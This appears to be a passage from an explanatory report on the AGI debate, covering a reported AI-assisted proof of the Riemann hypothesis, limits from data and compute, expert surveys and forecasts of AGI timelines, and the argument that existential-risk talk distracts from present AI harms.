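Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks of the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked that version too. According to Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, a widely shared claim of a fatal flaw has not changed the experts' verdict.

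It is therefore reasonable to call this a proof, although people do not yet fully understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, which it does not prove. Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Two days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution and requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

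Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to one. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In March, Tao had said that a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If Tao was right, the proof is strong evidence against the view that systems like Claude can only recombine what is in their training data, at least when they work with an expert.

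### Driving and housework

LeCun responded to the excitement by saying that machines still cannot drive everywhere or do what an eight-year-old can do around the house. This is mostly true. Engineers grade self-driving from level 0 to level 5, and a level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless taxis are level 4. They need no driver but operate only within set areas and conditions. Readers quoted by NDTV replied that such cars already carry customers and drive better than people do. This is a fair point about the cars' usefulness, but they are still level 4.

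Another reader objected that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had 17 years of training. LeCun can't easily dismiss this, because his own argument about children's vision counts a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours as data. By that count, an eight-year-old has had over 30,000 hours of practice at seeing, and has spent much of that time moving and handling objects too. The 20 hours show how quickly a person can build on that experience. A fair test would compare those 20 hours with the extra driving data a network needs after it has learned about the physical world from video and other tasks.

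LeCun could answer that no current system learns as much from any amount of video as a child learns in those years. He may be right, and the dishwashing robot in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet does not yet exist. But if AGI means the ability to do people's intellectual work, a system might reach it without being able to drive or stack plates. Shortcomings at these tasks are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI can do everything people can do, which Musk's talk of superintelligence seemed to imply.

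### Research, freelance jobs and learning at work

Failures at office work are more relevant to AGI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the papers. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and neither model is the newest. Still, they suggest that AI has become better at running experiments than at producing research that experts accept, which software cannot score.

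Tests on paid work give very different results depending on the jobs chosen. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) used 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animation, architecture and game design. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Around the same time, for OpenAI's *GDPval*, professionals in 44 occupations compared AI work with a human expert's. They rated the best model's work at least as good in nearly half of cases, and in about 71 per cent for a model released that December.

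GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and usually required one document, such as a spreadsheet or a report. The freelance projects often needed many files in specialised formats that had to work together, and one bad file could spoil the job. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore each cite a fair test of "real work" that supports their view. Both results are about a year old, so neither shows what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

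A human freelancer also learns a client's tastes over a few months. A deployed model's parameters normally don't change, so it starts each new conversation with the abilities it had when training ended. Developers could keep training it on its daily work, but learning the new material can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. Most products instead save notes and add them to the model's input when they seem relevant.

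Notes work well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skills that people cannot easily put into words. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending in the next student with written notes on what went wrong. The comparison may be too harsh, since a model can take in thousands of pages of notes and examples at once, and a developer can use a year's corrections to train the next version. But that training would follow the developer's schedule, and the client may need the mistake fixed sooner.

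### Text, computation and power

Developers may run short of training text before they overcome these weaknesses. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that training would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By their estimate, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has used a fifteenth of the supply, so doubling the training data four more times would use up the rest.

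Developers can reuse text, however. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same data up to four times helped almost as much as training on new data. Developers can also use text written by other models, images and video. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored more than it needs existing text, and computers can generate many such problems in mathematics and programming.

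But reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, learning whether it passed provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, which is never more than 1. For a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time, it is about 0.08 bits, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. Pretraining provides a signal at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord, using OpenAI's published charts, estimated in 2025 that a 10,000-fold increase in computation for reinforcement learning improved results about as much as a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of answering. Early gains were cheap because companies had started from a very small amount. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

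One reply is that one bit of information about whether a program works can be more useful than many bits about which word comes next in a text. Developers can also score intermediate steps, which gives the model more feedback per attempt. Ord's estimate comes from a few early models, and better training methods could change it.

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. They thought one site might draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts. Epoch estimated that the largest operating AI data centre was drawing about 0.95 gigawatts by September 2026. If training computation grows fourfold each year, it will reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level between six and seven years after that model's release, or around 2030. Companies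 can spread training over several sites or find more efficient methods, but growth at this rate cannot continue for long after that without an enormous expansion of power and chip supply. This supports the claim that AGI may take a long time if it has not arrived by then, but not the claim that current methods could never produce it.

### Who gets the credit?

Marcus does not accept that the Riemann proof counts against him. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result amazing but says that Alpöge guided the work extensively, and that it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people took years to write. Both are symbolic tools of the kind Marcus had said networks would need. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not carry over to much else.

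Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives Claude more of the credit. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end and made suggestions that astonished him. This is still a collaboration, so it would probably not satisfy Brundage's condition of little or no human involvement. Marcus also counts the proof's supposed 250,000 pages against its elegance, but Alpöge later said the figure was a joke. The real number was about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sernau's version appeared three days after Marcus wrote.

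The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Claude is a general model that also writes software and drafts letters. Marcus has a stronger point about Lean, since a model that can check its work gets much further than it would alone. But the two components do very different jobs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes AI models as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". The checker does not supply ideas about prime numbers, and Lean existed for over a decade without anyone using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

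The best way to measure how much each component contributed would be to remove one and test the system without it. Nobody has reported doing this for the Riemann proof, but results from the IMO allow a rough comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal proof systems, scored 28 out of 42 and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, a version of Gemini that wrote ordinary English scored 35 within the contest's four and a half hours. This was not a controlled experiment, because the problems and the networks were different, but within a year a formal checker was no longer needed for problems of that difficulty.

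Some enthusiasts thought that pretraining ever larger networks on text would be enough, and they were probably wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that gains from pretraining had levelled off. The biggest advances since then have relied on reinforcement learning and extended reasoning. Marcus deserves some credit for doubting that scale alone would be enough, but less for his remedy, which was to build symbols into the design of the system. Developers instead mostly trained ordinary networks to write code and use existing tools. Both the networks and the tools are part of current methods, so their successes count against the claim that current methods cannot achieve them.

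Marcus also made a narrower prediction in 2024, that methods relying on verification would help more with mathematics than with other fields. That has held up well so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts something close to it but draws a much more alarming conclusion. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. The two disagree partly about how much valuable work can be tested easily and reliably. The bet with Brundage will provide some evidence, because its ten tasks include some with results a computer can check, such as formalised proofs and programs, and others with results it can't, such as an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

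## What surveys and forecasts show about expert opinion

Marcus and Musk are famous partly for their strong views, so their record is a poor guide to what most researchers think. Surveys reach many more people, but the results depend on who replies and how the questions are worded.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a March 2025 report by the professional association AAAI. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey as a whole had 475 respondents. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents answered before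 GPT-5 existed, when models trained to reason at length were at most about six months old.

AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, whether it was possible, or whether current approaches would work with something added. A researcher who thought AI needed one more invention, and expected it next year, should still have answered "unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question by replacing "current AI approaches" with "large language models", and its headline omitted scaling. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms exist. This doesn't show whether they thought AGI was possible, since someone who thought it impossible would also see no reason to stop.

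Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76 per cent is a share of those who answered on AGI, not of all 475 people, as press reports usually present it. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who chose AGI was within that range, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Even with that few people, such a large majority is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-selection is a bigger problem, which AAAI warns about in the chapter on embodied AI.

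The respondents also had a lot of faith in symbolic methods, which Marcus favours too. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. People who have spent years on these methods may know the weaknesses of neural networks unusually well, but they also have a professional interest in those weaknesses lasting.

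A smaller poll shows why researchers' doubts about current methods are a poor guide to when they expect AGI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The published percentages imply that 68 people thought AGI already existed (23) or expected it within two years (25) or in three to five years (20). But 54 people said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Because the poll had only 103 respondents, at least 19 must have given both answers. Only four thought AGI was impossible.

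### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of machine-learning papers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the October 2023 round, which used nearly the same questions as earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

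These answers are inconsistent, and in a surprising direction. A machine that can do every task can do every task in every occupation, so for any year $y$

$$P(\text{all occupations by } y) \ge P(\text{all tasks by } y)$$

The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The reversal may have occurred because, before giving a date for occupations, people considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had to name one that would be among the last to be automated, which probably made them think about the hardest cases. Others may have felt that a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

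| Responses collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Asking about occupations instead of tasks in 2023 changed the date by more than five times as much, and the researchers still don't know why the gap between the two answers is so large. The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the responses, so the 2042 date doesn't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

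AI Impacts also asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the probability of a milestone within a certain number of years, and the others give the number of years until it reaches a certain probability. The first method tends to produce later dates. The researchers then fit a curve $F_i$ to each person's answers and average the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

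The headline year is the one in which the average probability, $F(t)$, reaches 50 per cent, but few respondents may themselves give a 50 per cent chance by that year. If one expert gives a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and another gives 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which neither expert believes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting a range. Treating tasks and occupations together, it gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

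### A demanding definition and two easier ones

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In the April and May 2026 survey, FRI counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

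The word "every" makes this standard much harder to meet than it may sound. If there were 100 such occupations, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard by some year, the chance that all 100 met it would be only 37 per cent. The chances are not independent, since one better model would help with many jobs at once, but a single occupation that was slow to meet the standard could still delay AGI for years.

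For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year, assuming that this happens. It did not ask directly when AGI would exist. The median expert gave a probability of 80 per cent and a year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

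News reports can easily lose the assumption behind the 2050 figure. Without it, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%$$

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which would be in about 2057 if the conditional chance rose steadily between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. FRI's definition of AGI is also not entirely consistent. In a footnote, FRI describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from very good professionals to the best, but no longer requires success in every occupation.

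Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used in the old Loebner Prize contest
- score 90 per cent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- beat three quarters of high-school students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages
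- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in under 100 hours of play

The "general AI" question also has four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound against judges trying to expose it as a machine. It must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must average at least 90 per cent on a broad exam of academic subjects, with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-style programming problems.

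On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the second (about 1,900). Both medians were recorded before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, so the date for the first milestone may partly reflect the time it will take somebody to organise a suitable test.

Metaculus's question about general AI requires a system to work with a robot, which FRI's does not, but its intellectual requirements are far easier to meet. A system could pass exams and hold a convincing two-hour conversation and still be a poor lawyer or accountant. Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 are therefore about different events, and a person could consistently believe both.

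In an earlier question, from 2025, FRI described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. After a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI agreed to describe them instead as the probability that each scenario would be the best match. The slow scenario already included very capable AI, so a panelist who expected much less would still have had to choose it.

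### Who replies, and what they stand to gain

For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, taken from papers at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. With so few replies, a modest difference in willingness to answer can greatly distort the result. If half of researchers expected AGI soon, and 15 per cent of them replied but only 5 per cent of the others did, the response rate would be 10 per cent, and three quarters of the replies would come from people who expected AGI soon.

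In 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most of the groups it compared had replied at similar rates. This eases concern about bias in characteristics that researchers can check for non-respondents, but they cannot check non-respondents' opinions about AGI. The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio reports that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its sample.

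This matters because company employees see unreleased models and may know things that outsiders don't. They also have more to gain from predicting early dates. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026, and notes that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. Academics have interests too, since many compete for grants to study alternatives to LLMs. Aguilera Briones says that a definition is not false just because its author profits from it. The same applies to forecasts, and the best way to check a forecaster who has a stake in the answer is to look at their past predictions.

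### Three explanations for the spread

The median dates forecast for AGI range from 2028 to 2098. One explanation is that nobody can forecast AGI. Another is that people can forecast AGI under each definition, and the dates differ because the forecasts use different definitions. A third is that experts are bad at this kind of forecasting.

Different definitions explain much of the difference between Metaculus and FRI, but not AI Impacts' result, because the question about occupations should have produced the earlier date. That result suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view about events decades away and form one in response to the wording of the question.

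A precise definition also leaves a lot of uncertainty. FRI's experts were all answering about the same definition, yet the middle half of their median forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between forecasters}$$

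Across all the questions, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. If the experts came to agree on both the definition and the evidence, but each remained as unsure as before, the variance would fall by about half. The standard deviation, which measures the spread in years, would fall by only about 30 per cent, because $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, so most of the spread would remain.

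### Forecasts that have come due

Experts' forecasts can be partly checked against what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent probability, and experts in the field 8.6 per cent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so (FRI, 2025). One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and experts in the field 24.6 per cent. The four results are not independent, because the same burst of progress helped to produce all of them.

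*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2017) describes AI Impacts' first survey, which asked about many specific tasks. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

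| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants in about 2050 | 2016 | Reported in 2025 |
| AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | 2016 | Happened by about 2023 |
| A robot folds laundry like a shop assistant by about 2022 | 2016 | Did not happen by then |
| 2.3 to 8.6 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| 60 per cent chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 2025 | Proof announced in November 2026 |
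| 80 per cent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

An early proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, does not make the panel's forecast of 60 per cent by 2040 wrong. Spread evenly over the years, however, that forecast would have implied less than a 10 per cent chance of a solution by November 2026. The panel's forecast about METR's time horizons also looks slow. When the survey began, the longest 80 per cent horizon was about an hour and a half, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview achieved most of that increase before the survey closed.

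The median expert expected that in 2030 AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If the length of task that AI can complete this reliably kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, it would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 in less than six months. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

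Experts have forecast poorly on mathematics and software, and their errors were mostly in the same direction. This counts against the idea that nobody can forecast AI, because a consistent error can be partly corrected. It also suggests that experts learn too slowly from their mistakes, since someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should move it now. AI Impacts' date for all tasks has moved earlier in each new survey, from 2061 to 2059, then 2047 and 2042. These three moves are only weak evidence of slow learning, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would be earlier one time in eight.

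Forecasters who follow the field more closely have also changed their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines around the end of 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

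By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He complains that many people are only now making changes that earlier evidence justified.

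An automated AI researcher would not meet FRI's definition of AGI unless it could also do every other non-physical job well and cheaply. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 and the FRI panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore both be right, though an AI that greatly speeds up AI research would probably bring the later date forward.

FRI's forecast of 2050 is the best recent evidence that AGI is unlikely soon, but a sceptic who relies on it has to account for the panel's record of underestimating AI. One possible defence is that experts underestimated AI mainly on tasks where software can check the answers, and that most office work cannot be checked this way. If so, 2050 could still be about right. But if progress on mathematics and software carries over to the rest of office work, 2050 is probably too late, and the resolved forecasts do not show by how many years.

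## The argument that distant risks distract from present harms

Even if AGI is as far off as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, governments, companies and charities have to decide long before it arrives how much effort to spend on its dangers. Many critics think the effort is already too great, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Their complaint usually combines two theses:

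- The causal thesis: talk of existential risk reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms, compared with what those harms would otherwise have received.
- The normative thesis: present harms deserve priority over existential risk.

The word "distraction" implies both a causal thesis, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and a judgement that present harms deserve that attention more. A driver who looks up from the radio to the road has shifted their attention, but the road is not a distraction. Someone who thinks extinction is the greater danger could therefore accept the causal thesis and welcome the shift. A critic could also find that talk of extinction had taken nothing from work on bias, and still think the money spent on extinction should have gone to bias instead. Evidence about attention is therefore relevant only to the causal thesis.

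### The critics of 2023

The argument has mostly been made in newspapers, blogs and interviews. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that sets it out systematically.

One early statement of the argument came three days after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asking for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as finding ways to identify synthetic media, but accused it of ignoring present harms: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that damages public information, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make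 companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

Their statement contains both theses. Margaret Mitchell was closer to the normative one when she told the press, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on errors in face-analysis software, argued similarly in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) that AI does not have to be superintelligent to kill somebody, since a self-driving car can do so by failing to detect a pedestrian. She also made the causal claim that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones.

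Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute researcher who wrote about the AGI debate in *Science*, told El País in April 2024 that AI was very unlikely to get out of control and destroy humanity. She said that focusing entirely on this idea takes attention away from things that matter now.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, proposed two ways that talk of doomsday might do harm. First, the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that the industry's open letters were in effect determining who counted as an expert.

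### The critics of autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Marcus argued that venture capitalists invest billions more whenever somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. He considers the resulting concentration of power in OpenAI and Anthropic a danger in itself. He adds that people worried about extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars for their own work without demonstrating a solution. In 2023 Marcus did sign the letter asking for a pause, but not the later statement about extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

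In his essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball objects less to estimates of the risk than to how the industry has set the terms of the debate. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's posts could start a political scramble when informed people had been warning for years about disinformation, job losses and the hidden harm to people who prepare training data. He quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says that writing rules around "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that exists.

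Ethan Mollick makes a milder version of the argument. He told Mills that there were "1,000 other things" he was worried about that were already going to happen. But he also wanted more attention to AI's possible benefits, such as a tutor for everyone. So even if talk of extinction does crowd out other subjects, he would not want all of that attention to go to present harms instead.

### Share and amount

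Two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether attention to present harms has fallen. Suppose newspapers, funders and lawmakers give the dangers of AI 100 units of attention in one year. A warning of extinction then makes headlines, and the total rises to 160.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present harms | 80 | 90 |
| Existential risk | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |
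| Present harms as a share of the total | 80% | 56% |

Present harms get 10 more units of attention than before, but their share of attention has fallen by 24 percentage points. Nature's complaint that doomsday talk is dominating debates is about the share. Swoboda and colleagues are referring to the amount when they reply that attention to immediate concerns has not decreased and has sometimes grown.

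Present harms' share of attention and resources matters most where the total cannot grow. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited hours, so a smaller share of either is also a smaller amount. Research funding and the number of researchers can grow, so there the amount matters more than the share to the people who need help. A smaller share could still do damage if politicians judge a problem's importance by how prominent it is compared with others.

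Neither measure tests the causal claim, which requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning. The table would be the same whether the warning reduced attention to present harms or increased it. If that attention would have reached 100 units anyway, perhaps because more people were using AI, the warning reduced it by 10 units even though the total rose. If it would have stayed at 80, the warning added 10, perhaps by interesting politicians in AI generally.

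### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - more hype and investment in AI
   - executives who dominate discussion of public policy while calling for self-regulation
   - companies that frame public discussion around future risks
   - political leaders who focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI
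2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

The reconstructed argument concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. This is only a causal claim, since the argument includes no judgement about which harms matter more. For each proposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms.

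Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and that richer companies could spend more on present harms too. A defender of Marcus's claim can answer that ChatGPT may explain most of the rise but not all of it. The claim also covers a whole decade, and the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for starting a company that would build it carefully. This supports Marcus on where some of the money went, but it does not show that investors would have spent less on AI without those companies.

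The newsletter Big Technology argued in September 2026 that the warnings are a massive failure if they are marketing, because they could lead politicians to pause data centre construction and could damage the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. But this is a prediction about one episode, and investors might react to a warning differently from voters.

Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives' dominance by saying that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They add that executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. This partly misses Kak's point. Adding computer science professors to a list of executives still leaves out content moderators and people refused loans by an algorithm. And even if executives were already influential,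 talk of extinction could have made them more so. The objection works better against Kak's point about self-regulation, because a danger to the whole species is an unusually strong reason for governments to intervene.

Swoboda and colleagues find only limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests the company wanted to prevent discussion of harm in general. A defender of the distraction argument can reply that an apology during a scandal reveals little about what a company prefers to discuss, and that a company could silence employees about today's product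 while its executives talk about superintelligence. A count of companies' public statements would be better evidence than either example.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians therefore did not ignore present harms, but these cases do not show whether they would have done more about them if distant risks had received less attention, as the argument claims.

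Swoboda and colleagues concede that the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety emphasised existential risk, but they think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. The comparison holds only if present harms are local, yet companies sell the same biased model in many countries and often hire people in poorer ones to label its training data.

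They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always a fixed quantity, so the four effects could occur without any distraction. They do allow for some conflict, since cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data, for instance, helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

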